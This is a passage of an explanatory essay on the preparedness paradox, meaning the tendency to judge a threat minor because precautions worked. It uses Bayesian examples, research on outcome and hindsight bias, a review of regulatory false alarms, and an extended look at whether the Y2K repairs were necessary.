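# The preparedness paradox and the credibility cost of precautions against threats that never materialized

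## What the preparedness paradox is

Vaccination has made polio so rare that most people have never met anyone with the disease, and this success makes the vaccine look pointless. In *The prevention paradox*, Munshi (2020) quotes the public health researcher Darrell Hudson as saying that when there are no new cases, people tend to start asking why they need the vaccine.

The *preparedness paradox* is the mistake of judging that a threat was never serious because effective preparation kept the harm small. Juliette Kayyem, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, described it in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). She said that the more people prepare for bad things, the less destruction there is, and then everyone wonders why they bothered.

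In a hypothetical flood, two towns on the same river would each lose 100 houses if they did nothing. One town has built a mediocre levee and loses 60 houses, while the other has built a good one and loses none. The good levee saved 100 houses and the mediocre one saved 40, yet the town with the good levee is the one where somebody will question the spending at the next budget meeting. Something similar happens behind real levees. After enough years without a flood, people come to think of the land as free of floods, and they build on it.

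The paradox is not strictly a contradiction, because a flood can be dangerous and still do no damage. The right measure of the danger is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the precaution. It is a mistake to use the damage that occurred despite the precaution instead, but only that damage is visible. Better preparation therefore makes the threat appear milder, and the people who prepared best have the least visible evidence that their preparation was needed.

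The preparedness paradox arises because successful prevention is invisible, which is only one of the obstacles prevention faces. In *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, the physician Harvey Fineberg (2013) lists this among many others. Prevention lacks drama, and "statistical lives", people whom a programme saves but nobody can name, stir little feeling. The benefits often go to someone other than whoever paid. People also blame others more for harm caused by acting than for harm caused by failing to act. Most of these obstacles would make prevention hard to promote even before it had succeeded at anything. The essay *The paradox of prevention* illustrates the invisibility of success with an example from television. A hospital series can follow a patient through a life-or-death operation, whereas a series on prevention would have to invite viewers back next week to see whether Betty's blood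 pressure is still down.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, used it in July 1949 at Senate Committee on Armed Services hearings on a proposed toll crossing of San Francisco Bay (*Easement for Construction of Toll Crossing of San Francisco Bay*, 1949). He meant that military preparedness was so expensive that too much of it could bankrupt the country, yet the army could not do its job without it. His paradox concerned how much to spend beforehand, not how people misjudge a threat afterward.

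Writers also use similar terms for other things. In *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, Day and Dennis mean the failure of organisations to act on a credible warning when they cannot tell when the trouble will come. That is a separate problem, because it occurs before any precaution exists. The two may well reinforce each other, since a firm that regrets its last precaution has one more reason to ignore the next warning.

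This sense of the term became common with COVID-19. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and workplaces to slow the virus, and commentators quickly saw that success would make these measures look unnecessary. *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*, an article in Maclean's, predicted that the better people did at flattening the curve of infections, the more they would question whether they had needed to try so hard. It warned that this could make it harder to ask for sacrifices over climate change. It also quotes Emilie Mazzacurati, the founder of a climate risk firm, as saying that "if you do things right, it means you're never proven right". The worry about climate policy goes beyond the paradox itself, because it assumes that disappointment over one precaution spreads to precautions against a different threat.

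### The prevention paradox and the self-defeating prophecy

Both Munshi and the Maclean's writer called the phenomenon a paradox of *prevention*, which has caused a fair amount of confusion because epidemiologists already used that term for a different idea. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described it in the early 1980s, using heart disease as his example. In *Präventionsparadox*, an entry in a German public health glossary, Franzkowiak explains that a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it, while a measure that greatly benefits a small group at high risk does little for the population as a whole.

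Seat belts show how the first part works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that belts save 100 lives a year among a million drivers. Each driver then has a one in 10,000 chance of being saved that year, and nearly all of them will buckle up every day without it ever making a difference. Rose's paradox concerns how a benefit is spread over people, so it would remain even if every driver knew and accepted these figures. The preparedness paradox is a mistake that people would no longer make if they could fully see what would have happened without the precautions.

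The two ideas merge in discussions of vaccination, where Franzkowiak observes that people use the term differently. In the sequence Franzkowiak describes, a vaccine that most people accept reduces the number of cases, and the public becomes less aware of the disease and its real danger. The vaccine's side effects, which people can still see, begin to look worse than the illness. Trust falls, fewer people get vaccinated, and new outbreaks can follow, which may make people more willing to get vaccinated again. This is the preparedness paradox under the other name, and it also shows that the error can correct itself through people falling ill.

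The other closely related idea is the *self-defeating prophecy*, a prediction that prompts the behaviour that stops it from coming true. Once people hear a forecast, it influences what they do. Mica (2015) recounts in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* that in 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton included public predictions among the reasons why actions have consequences that nobody anticipated.

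*Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, discusses an example that was still unfolding. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that if the virus spread unchecked in Britain, about half a million people would die and demand for intensive care beds would be 30 times the supply. With the best mix of milder measures, the kind the government then favoured, 250,000 people would die and demand would be eight times the supply. Within days the government moved to much stricter measures. Neil Ferguson, the lead author, then lowered the number of deaths he expected, and sceptics claimed he had admitted he was wrong. Ferguson replied that he had lowered it because of the new measures, and that his estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed.

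Ferguson was right on the logic. The half million deaths were a forecast for a Britain that did nothing. Because Britain did act, the lower death toll could neither refute nor confirm the forecast. Boudry grants that the projections may have been wrong because of a faulty assumption or modelling error. He claims only that a critic of the lockdown must judge it against the deaths that would have occurred without it, rather than the deaths that did occur, and he leaves open how that comparison comes out.

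A self-defeating prophecy is about how a warning changes events, while the preparedness paradox is about what people conclude afterwards. The two often occur together, as they did with Imperial's projections, but either can occur alone. If a forecast of holiday traffic sends enough drivers onto other roads, the jam never forms, and hardly anyone thinks worse of the forecaster. A town can build a levee as a routine precaution, without a forecast of any particular flood, and its residents can still come to see it as a waste.

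### Four things that can lie behind a quiet outcome

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the preparation worked, but often nobody knows whether it did. A *quiet outcome*, meaning a period in which the feared harm is not seen, has at least four possible explanations.

One is *averted harm*, which is harm that would have occurred without the precaution and did not occur because of it. A householder wraps the pipes in the loft before a hard frost, and pipes that would have burst stay whole. Sometimes a neighbour's unwrapped pipes burst, which shows what the wrapping prevented. In her NPR interview, Kayyem gave a larger example from the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011. By her account, the Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima and was hit harder, but its staff had prepared to shut it down safely and it did not melt down, while Fukushima did.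 Few precautions can be judged against such a clear comparison. Without one, people can easily conclude that the threat was never serious. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh noted that people no longer talk about acid rain or the hole in the ozone layer, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about, although governments had restricted the pollutants that caused both.

A quiet outcome can also mean *unneeded insurance*, a precaution that was sensible given the odds, against a danger that happened not to arise. Most people who insure their house against fire never have one. Their policy prevented nothing and paid out nothing, but buying it was still the right decision. In Kayyem's other example, governments in the Indian Ocean region taught the public to run for high ground when the sea draws back, after the 2004 tsunami, which she says killed 250,000 people. When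 a later undersea earthquake set off the alarms, people ran, and no tsunami came. She calls this a success, since far fewer people would have died had there been one. That is fair if it means that the alarm was justified and the system worked as intended, but the alarm did not save lives that day, since there was no tsunami.

A *false alarm* is a warning that the evidence available at the time did not support. Suppose a mechanic measures a car's brake pads, finds them well within the safe limit, and tells the owner to replace them at once or risk a crash. The owner pays, and the car does not crash. To the owner, this looks the same as averted harm or unneeded insurance. With both a false alarm and unneeded insurance, the money prevented nothing, and the only difference is what the person giving the warning had reason to believe at the time. The outcome alone cannot show whether a warning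 was reckless, so someone has to check the evidence behind it, which here is the brake pad measurement.

The remaining possibility is that the danger is real but arrives later than forecast. Suppose a heating engineer says that an old boiler will not last the winter. It does, the owner concludes that engineers always say this, and the boiler fails the following January. Day and Dennis mention Bill Gates's 2015 talk, in which he warned that the world was not ready for the next pandemic. Anyone who checked on that warning in 2018 would have found no such pandemic and could have dismissed it as a false alarm. This is perhaps the worst of the four possibilities, because people can lose interest just before the harm occurs.

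The preparedness paradox, in the strict sense, arises only when a precaution averted harm. In the other three cases, the precaution did not prevent the harm during the quiet period, and people who say so are correct, but that doesn't necessarily mean the precaution was foolish. A single case can also fit more than one category. For example, a lockdown might prevent many deaths even though the forecast that prompted it was too high, in which case its defenders and critics are both partly right.

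Public argument tends to skip all this and settle on one of two readings. One is that a quiet outcome exposes the threat as a hoax. People who accept this may remove protection that was working, or punish a warner who made a reasonable call and got lucky. The opposite reading, more common among people who prepare for disasters professionally, is that each quiet outcome proves the preparation worked. Kayyem says of the preparedness paradox that "you never can win". But if warners can claim vindication whether or not disaster strikes, they can never be shown wrong, and nobody can learn anything from their record. That habit keeps useless precautions funded and shields careless forecasters from criticism. It is as much an error as calling every quiet outcome a hoax, and the existence of a real paradox makes it more tempting, because people can cite the paradox whenever someone asks an awkward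 question about cost.

### Three cases and two questions

Three episodes make the argument more concrete. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies repaired computer systems that stored the year as two digits. The date passed with little visible disruption, and people have argued ever since about how much of the work was necessary. In 2009 European governments ordered vaccine against H1N1, a new strain of influenza. The strain turned out milder than they had feared, and much of the vaccine went unused. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared misuse. The company released it in stages over the following months and later gained a reputation for exaggerating the danger.

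In each case people paid for a precaution and saw little or none of the harm, and many concluded that they had been cheated. A quiet outcome can carry a *credibility cost*, a loss of trust in the warner and of support for later precautions. One question is whether that cost is large and lasting or mostly something that worried experts assume. The other is how anyone who asks the public or a company to pay for preparation, including a regulator of AI, can justify it when success would leave no visible harm.

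## What can be concluded when the feared harm does not occur

When a feared harm does not occur, that is some evidence, though not proof, that the threat was never real, because a real threat sometimes causes harm despite precautions. How strong the evidence is depends mostly on how well the precaution worked.

### How far belief in the threat should fall

Suppose a government faces 1,000 threats over many years, each with a 30% chance of ending in disaster if nobody acts. The government takes precautions against all of them, which prevent 90% of the disasters that would otherwise occur.

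Without the precautions, 300 of the 1,000 threats would end in disaster. The precautions prevent 270 of those disasters and 30 happen anyway, while the other 700 threats would come to nothing regardless. The public sees 970 threats pass without disaster, 270 of them (27.8%) because of the precautions. Someone who initially gave a threat a 30% chance of being real should therefore lower that estimate only slightly, to 27.8%, when no disaster occurs.

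The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let q be the chance that harm would occur without the precaution, and let e be the share of such harm that the precaution stops. The chance that a threat is real and still ends quietly is q × e. The chance of a quiet outcome of any kind is 1 minus the chance that a disaster gets through, which is q × (1 − e). Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

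chance that the threat was real = (q × e) / (1 − q × (1 − e))

"Real" here means only that harm would have occurred without the precaution. The other 72.2% of cases without harm in the example could be unneeded insurance or false alarms, and the formula does not separate the two.

If the precaution stops only half of the disasters, belief that the threat was real should fall from 30% to 17.6% after a year without harm. If it stops none, belief should fall to zero, since a real threat would have caused visible harm. Two people who both started at 30% can therefore see the same quiet year and end up at 27.8% and zero without either reasoning badly. They disagree about e, the share of disasters the precaution stops, which one puts at 90% and the other at zero.

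If an observer is unsure of e, the share of disasters the precaution prevents, a quiet outcome should make her both more doubtful that the threat was real and more confident that the precaution works. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat is real, and that the precaution is equally likely to stop 90% of disasters or none. After a quiet outcome, she should put the chance that the threat was real at 16%, and the chance that the precaution works should rise from 50% to 58%.

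Defenders of a precaution have an incentive to claim a high value of e. If they claim that it prevents every disaster, the formula leaves belief in the threat at 30% no matter how many years pass without harm. That claim needs evidence beyond the absence of harm, such as what happened in a similar place that took no precaution.

The calculation also assumes that a real threat would have struck by now. If a real threat has a 50% chance of striking in the first year, a quiet first year should lower belief that the threat is real only from 30% to 17.6%, even if nobody took precautions. The possibility of delay weakens the evidence as much as a precaution that works half the time.

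### What should happen to the warner's reputation

When the feared harm does not occur, that also gives some evidence about the person who gave the warning. For example, an observer might not know whether she is listening to a careful warner, 30% of whose warnings are about real threats, or an alarmist, for whom only 3% are.

If precautions stop 90% of disasters, no disaster follows 97% of the careful warner's warnings and 99.7% of the alarmist's. Because these figures are so close, one warning without a disaster should multiply the odds that the warner is an alarmist by only 1.03, and five in a row should multiply them by 1.15. After those five, an observer who started at even odds would put the probability that the warner is an alarmist at about 53%.

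The result is very different if the precautions do nothing, because the careful warner's threats then pass without harm only 70% of the time, compared with 97% for the alarmist's. One quiet outcome should multiply the odds that the warner is an alarmist by 1.39, and five should multiply them by 5.1, which raises the observer's probability from 50% to 84%. Five uneventful warnings can therefore be almost no evidence of alarmism or fairly strong evidence of it, depending on e. Some loss of trust is reasonable in either case, and it is a mistake only to the extent that it exceeds these figures. Studies of the cry-wolf effect examine how much trust people actually withdraw.

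When precautions work well, counting outcomes is a poor way to tell a careful warner from an alarmist, and an alarmist can carry on for a very long time without being exposed by his record. A disaster that happens despite the precautions is ten times as likely after a careful warner's warning as after an alarmist's, and it would take about 84 outcomes without a disaster to cancel the evidence from one such disaster. If the precautions do nothing, about seven are enough.

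### When a precaution is worth its cost

Under the *cost-loss rule*, a precaution is sensible given the odds if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. That prevented harm is calculated by multiplying the chance of the loss by its size and by the share of it that the precaution stops.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a £100bn loss, and a £2bn precaution would prevent it 80% of the time. The precaution is worth 5% × 80% × £100bn, or £4bn, which is twice its price. In 100 such situations, on average, the danger does not arise in 95, the precaution stops it in four, and the loss occurs anyway in one. The government spends £200bn and saves £400bn. Yet in 99 of the 100, the public sees only that money was spent and no loss occurred. A critic who says the money prevented nothing is right in 95 of those cases and wrong in four, but the public cannot tell which cases are which.

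The decision theorist Ward Edwards called a decision a bet and wrote that judging it must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes this line with approval.

The rule is reliable only if the numbers that go into it are accurate, and these often come from the people who want the money. The £2bn precaution breaks even if the chance of the loss is 2.5%. If the true chance is 1%, the precaution is worth only £0.8bn and the government has wasted £1.2bn. The public would almost certainly see no harm in that case either. The rule also compares a precaution only with doing nothing, so an expensive precaution can pass even if a cheaper one would have done nearly as well.

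### Why people judge by the result

Baron and Hershey tested whether people judge a decision separately from its outcome. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it failed and the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

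This is *outcome bias*, which means letting a result affect the judgement of a decision when the result is not evidence of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey accept that results are often fair evidence. When observers don't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reason to suspect careless thinking. Observers can also learn about the odds from a series of results, much as they can learn about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards. The reputation calculation uses results in this second way. The experiment ruled out both uses by giving the students all the relevant information the physician had. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

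The finding held up when *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The study tested only this scenario, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others. Unlike the students, most of these participants said that the outcome *should* count, and only 44 leaned against it. Reminding such people that good decisions can turn out badly may not be enough, because they don't accept that judging a decision by its outcome is a mistake.

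Outcome bias doesn't necessarily hurt precautions, since people who judge by results ought to be pleased with a year without a disaster. The bias works against a precaution when people treat its cost as the result, and another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests when they will. Forty students rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of winning $300. When he took the $200, the students rated his choice 15.1 if they read that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they read that it would have won.

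Taking a precaution resembles taking the certain $200, because it means giving something up to avoid a gamble. The students in the experiment were told how the gamble would have turned out, but nobody can tell the public what would have happened without a precaution, so people have to guess. Those who think the precaution did nothing will assume that the gamble would have paid off, and they will judge the decision more harshly. Baron and Hershey did not test this situation, but if their result extends to it, a low estimate of e would hurt a precaution's reputation in two ways. It would make the absence of harm stronger evidence that the threat was small, and it would lead people to rate the decision lower through outcome bias.

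Results also affect whom people are willing to trust next time. In the last experiment, members of a university class imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. Some read that the student tried the unknown deck, lost, switched to the half-red deck and lost again. The switch was sensible, since the first loss suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards. Others read that the student won with the unknown deck, switched anyway and won again. Of the 15 people who changed their minds about letting the losing student choose for them, 12 became less willing. Of the 14 who changed their minds about the winning student, 13 became more willing, although switching after a win was the worse decision. About half of each group did not change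 their minds.

*Hindsight bias* is a separate error, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely that result looked beforehand. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff had students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimate the chances of four possible endings. Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those not told the ending. In all 24 comparisons, which covered several stories, students judged the ending they had been told more likely than students told no ending did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In two further experiments,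 people who knew the ending overestimated what they and others would have known without it.

When the feared harm does not occur, hindsight bias would make its absence look predictable. If Fischhoff's average shift applied here, a threat that had looked 30% likely would seem in retrospect to have been about 19% likely, and the officials who acted on it would seem to have missed something obvious. People can reasonably lower their estimate of a threat after no harm occurs, but it is a mistake to judge the officials by that lower estimate, which they could not have had when they acted.

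Fischhoff also found that surprising outcomes shifted estimates more than expected ones did. Hindsight bias should therefore matter less for precautions against rare disasters, where almost everyone expected nothing to happen. But even a small shift can make a good decision look wasteful. If people remember the 5% chance in the £2bn example as 2%, the precaution appears to have been worth only £1.6bn.

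The evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed than the evidence for outcome bias. FORRT's replication register, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, one successful and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, though an exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a small effect. The other failed attempt may not be independent of theirs, since its summary is worded almost identically. Both Chen's and Seda's teams repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore an ending they already know, rather than the one that asks for plain estimates. Given this record, it would be unwise to rest much of the explanation for the preparedness paradox on hindsight bias.

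### How many alleged false alarms were false

These biases suggest that people will sometimes call a precaution a false alarm when it was not one. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens in environmental and health regulation. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions, then compared each with the conclusions of scientific panels and published research.

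A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
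| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, US regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the US government's 1971 decision to have more maize planted in case a crop disease returned.

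Even the four cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be false alarms are not clear ones, because that judgment rests on later evidence, not on what regulators knew at the time. For example, US regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists concluded only later that it does not affect people in the same way, so the label looks more like a reasonable precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

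The 1976 swine flu campaign is harder to classify. Early that year a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, and President Ford asked Congress for $135m to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December officials had received 107 reports, including six deaths. No epidemic followed, and press coverage was harsh.

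The original decision was easy to defend by the cost-loss rule. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States $3.9bn. Even if vaccination prevented only half of a loss that size, a 7% chance of a pandemic would have justified spending $135m. This calculation leaves out the people harmed by the vaccine and the lawsuits, which probably cost about as much as the campaign itself. However, a British test on six volunteers and an American study of monkeys both suggested that the virus was mild. One member of the government's advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but officials thought that distribution would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner conclude that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. A critic could accept that and still say that the government should have taken the stockpiling proposal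 more seriously.

Four out of 88 is not a reliable estimate of how often regulators raise false alarms, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of precautions. Critics had picked them out, and a handful of books supplied most of them. The study also favours precaution, as does the volume in which it was published. It concludes that fear of false positives is "misplaced" and that they are rare compared with cases where regulators acted too late, although it did not count those cases.

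The review first appeared in a journal as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more specific objection at the time, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He called the project an excellent idea but argued that the review used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the sorting involves some subjective judgement and that other researchers might arrive at a different number.

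The definition also keeps the count of false positives low. An expensive rule against a real but tiny risk fails the cost-loss test, but it isn't a false positive here because the risk exists. The 32 unsettled cases don't count either, although some of those risks may turn out to be imaginary. Leaving out the 11 alarms on which regulators never acted is odd when the concern is the credibility of people who warn. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led to no ban, but it frightened many parents, and large studies found no link.

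A fairer count would probably find more than four false alarms, though nobody knows how many more. The 28 real risks are harder to dispute. They include second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, along with acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, the two problems that Matt Walsh suggested had never been worth worrying about.

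## Whether the Y2K repairs were needed

Some of the Y2K repairs prevented trouble and many were a waste of money, but nobody has worked out how much was spent on each kind. People who did the repairs and people who doubted the repairs were needed have both cited the quiet New Year of 2000 as proof that they were right.

### The fault and how programmers repaired it

In the 1960s and 1970s computer storage was expensive, so programmers commonly stored a year as two digits. A computer that stores 1999 as 99 and 2000 as 00 will sort 2000 before 1999 and may reject a bank card that expires in 00 as a century out of date. It will also get ages wrong. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) gives two examples in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. In 1992 an infant class in the United States invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join, because her birth year of "88" made her seem to be four. At the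 German Opera in Berlin, payroll software read 2000 as 1900, treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old, and refused the parents a family subsidy.

Some personal computers had a related fault that would set their clocks back to 1980 at the start of 2000, and some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. The most alarming predictions were about *embedded systems*, the small computers built into equipment such as lifts and factory machinery. There were billions of these, and few organisations had a full list of the ones they owned.

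The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity for good, but programmers had to change programs, files and databases together, including those of other companies that shared the data. A cheaper method, called *windowing*, kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them. A program could read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Programmers could easily miss a place that needed the rule, and connected systems had to use the same cut-off. Windowing only postponed the problem, since a program with that rule would treat the year 2020 as 1920.

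Many companies replaced the whole system instead of repairing it. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more. Companies then tended to add new features, fall behind schedule and cut the testing short.

### What the repairs cost

The usual estimate of the worldwide cost is $300bn to $500bn, which Thomas says is "not well evidenced". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations, put private spending at about $200bn. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the country had spent $100bn, including $8.5bn by the federal government. In *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, Goodwin (2000) of Computer Weekly put Britain's cost at £20bn.

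These totals are hard to use in a cost-loss calculation because they include more than the price of the precaution. Many companies replaced ageing equipment that they would have had to replace eventually, and some made the first full inventory of their computer systems. The new equipment and the inventories would have had some value even if the date fault had not existed.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

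In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but that most of the spending was wasted. He had said much the same in newspaper articles in 1999, so his view did not come from hindsight, though by 2005 he had a prediction to defend.

Quiggin argues that faults should have started to appear before the new year, because many systems calculate dates in advance and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. An earlier version of the paper, *The Y2K scare* (2004), cites a forecast by Gartner, a consultancy that had helped to spread concern about the bug: 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of 2000, or almost two failures in 2000 for every one in 1999. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin concluded that the best estimate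 of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even if all further repairs had stopped.

The absence of critical failures in 1999 is strong evidence against many such failures, but much weaker evidence against a few. Suppose ten critical failures were going to happen, each with a 35% chance of happening in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year would be about 1%. With two failures, it would be 42%.

The evidence also came too late to save most of the money. Thomas cites an estimate that the United States spent $34bn on Y2K in 1999. If the total was about $100bn, roughly two thirds of it was spent before 1999.

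Quiggin's other main evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late in the year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Eastern Europe, by Quiggin's account, ignored the problem almost entirely. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes Gartner's forecast that 15% of companies and government agencies in the best-prepared countries, including the United States, would have at least one mission-critical failure, compared with 33% in Italy, 50% in Germany and 66% in Russia. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries had serious disruption.

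The US government's Y2K council had worried about the country's 23 million small businesses, many of which were not ready, but few reported failures. The council explained afterwards that firms seldom report a problem they can fix quickly. In surveys taken before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them.

Quiggin replied that the council was describing a successful policy of *fix on failure*, which means repairing faults only when they appear. He thought this policy would have worked for the vast majority of systems, even in large companies and government agencies. Computers often fail, and organisations know how to cope. Engineers also design dangerous equipment to fail safely. For example, the gates at a level crossing close when the power goes off. Quiggin made an exception for a few mission-critical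 systems that must run continuously, such as aircraft navigation.

He also complained that nobody properly evaluated the programme afterwards. Australia is thought to have spent A$12bn, yet its official report was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. By contrast, the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* covered the lessons and benefits of the British programme, and the US senators judged that their country's spending had been necessary. But the senators relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, which can show that the decision to spend was reasonable at the time but not how much harm the repairs prevented.

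In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, the software professor Anthony Finkelstein also points out that nobody measured how often computer systems fail in an ordinary week. A list of things that went wrong in January 2000 means little without that figure.

### Why officials preferred to do too much

Quiggin thought that officials' expectations of blame explained the repairs better than pressure from consultants did. Consultants profited from the fear and added to it, but he did not think they had talked governments into the repairs. An official who argued for fix on failure would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if a system broke down. Arguing for checking everything carried almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong the official could say that the checks had worked.

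Suppose a repair costs £1m and would remove a 1% chance of a £10m failure. Its expected benefit is only £100,000, so by the cost-loss rule the organisation should not make the repair. But the manager who decides will probably approve it, because she is not spending her own money, and if the system failed, people would ask why she had ignored such a famous bug.

The threat of lawsuits added to the pressure to spend on repairs. Quiggin thought that a company whose systems failed after it skipped the repairs was almost certain to lose if sued, particularly in the United States, while companies saw little risk of blame for spending too much. He thought this helped explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common. Two weeks into 2000, Goodwin reported that American businesses were threatening to sue their suppliers over unnecessary work. Five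 years later, Quiggin noted that no litigation or other reckoning had followed.

Officials who expect to lose credibility if nothing goes wrong have a reason to prepare too little. The officials in charge of Y2K, however, expected blame only if something broke, which gave them a reason to prepare too much. This incentive does not prove that they prepared too much, because they would have had it even if the danger had been as serious as the warnings claimed.

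### The faults that testing found and the failures that happened

Thomas thinks the repairs were a major success. He led the international Y2K services of Deloitte's consulting business for several years and later audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic service. He saw far more of the work than Quiggin did, but he also had a stronger motive to believe it was worthwhile.

His best evidence comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock forward. In 1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set the reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual, and the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. About 10% of shops' Visa card readers could not handle cards that expired after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a while. When Chrysler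 set the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

In these cases, the engineers saw the system fail, so it is fairly clear that it would have failed without repairs, but less clear how much harm would have followed. The Swedish reactor stopped safely, as Quiggin said well-designed equipment does. A country can usually manage without one reactor for a while, although several stopping at once during a northern winter would be harder to manage. Sainsbury's, the British supermarket, faced more serious disruption. A senior IT manager there told Goodwin that its tills and important parts of its supply chain would have stopped.

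The tests also showed how rare the faults could be. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its factory machinery. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three devices, had a fault that needed repair. Kraft considered all of them critical, because it would have had to destroy any food that might be undercooked.

Some Y2K faults still caused problems. In the last days of December 1999, thousands of British retailers had trouble taking card payments because their new Racal terminals checked dates four working days ahead and could not recognise the year 2000. The retailers claimed to have lost $5m in sales.

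The most serious failure in Britain involved PathLAN, a laboratory computer system used by nine hospitals. From January 2000 it miscalculated the dates of birth of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told that they needed no further testing. The fault was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies born with the condition.

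This case is the best argument against relying on fix on failure. The policy works when a failure is obvious and easy to reverse, as when a ticket machine jams. PathLAN kept running but gave wrong answers, and by the time anyone noticed, it was too late for many of the women. A sensible policy would therefore check systems that can fail unnoticed as well as those that must run continuously. Quiggin's exception for mission-critical systems is probably too narrow, because a laboratory program that calculates a patient's risk can do serious harm even if it does not run continuously.

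The repairs also caused failures. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process intelligence from its satellites for two and a half hours. One Australian utility installed a replacement system so badly that it could not bill customers accurately. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. A full evaluation would count these losses against the programme.

### What the comparison between countries can settle

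Quiggin's comparison is not decisive, because Italy did quite a lot to prepare. Critics at the time said that the Italian government had spent only £1.6m. According to Gartner, that was just the running cost of the government's coordination office, and Italian businesses and government departments had spent billions.

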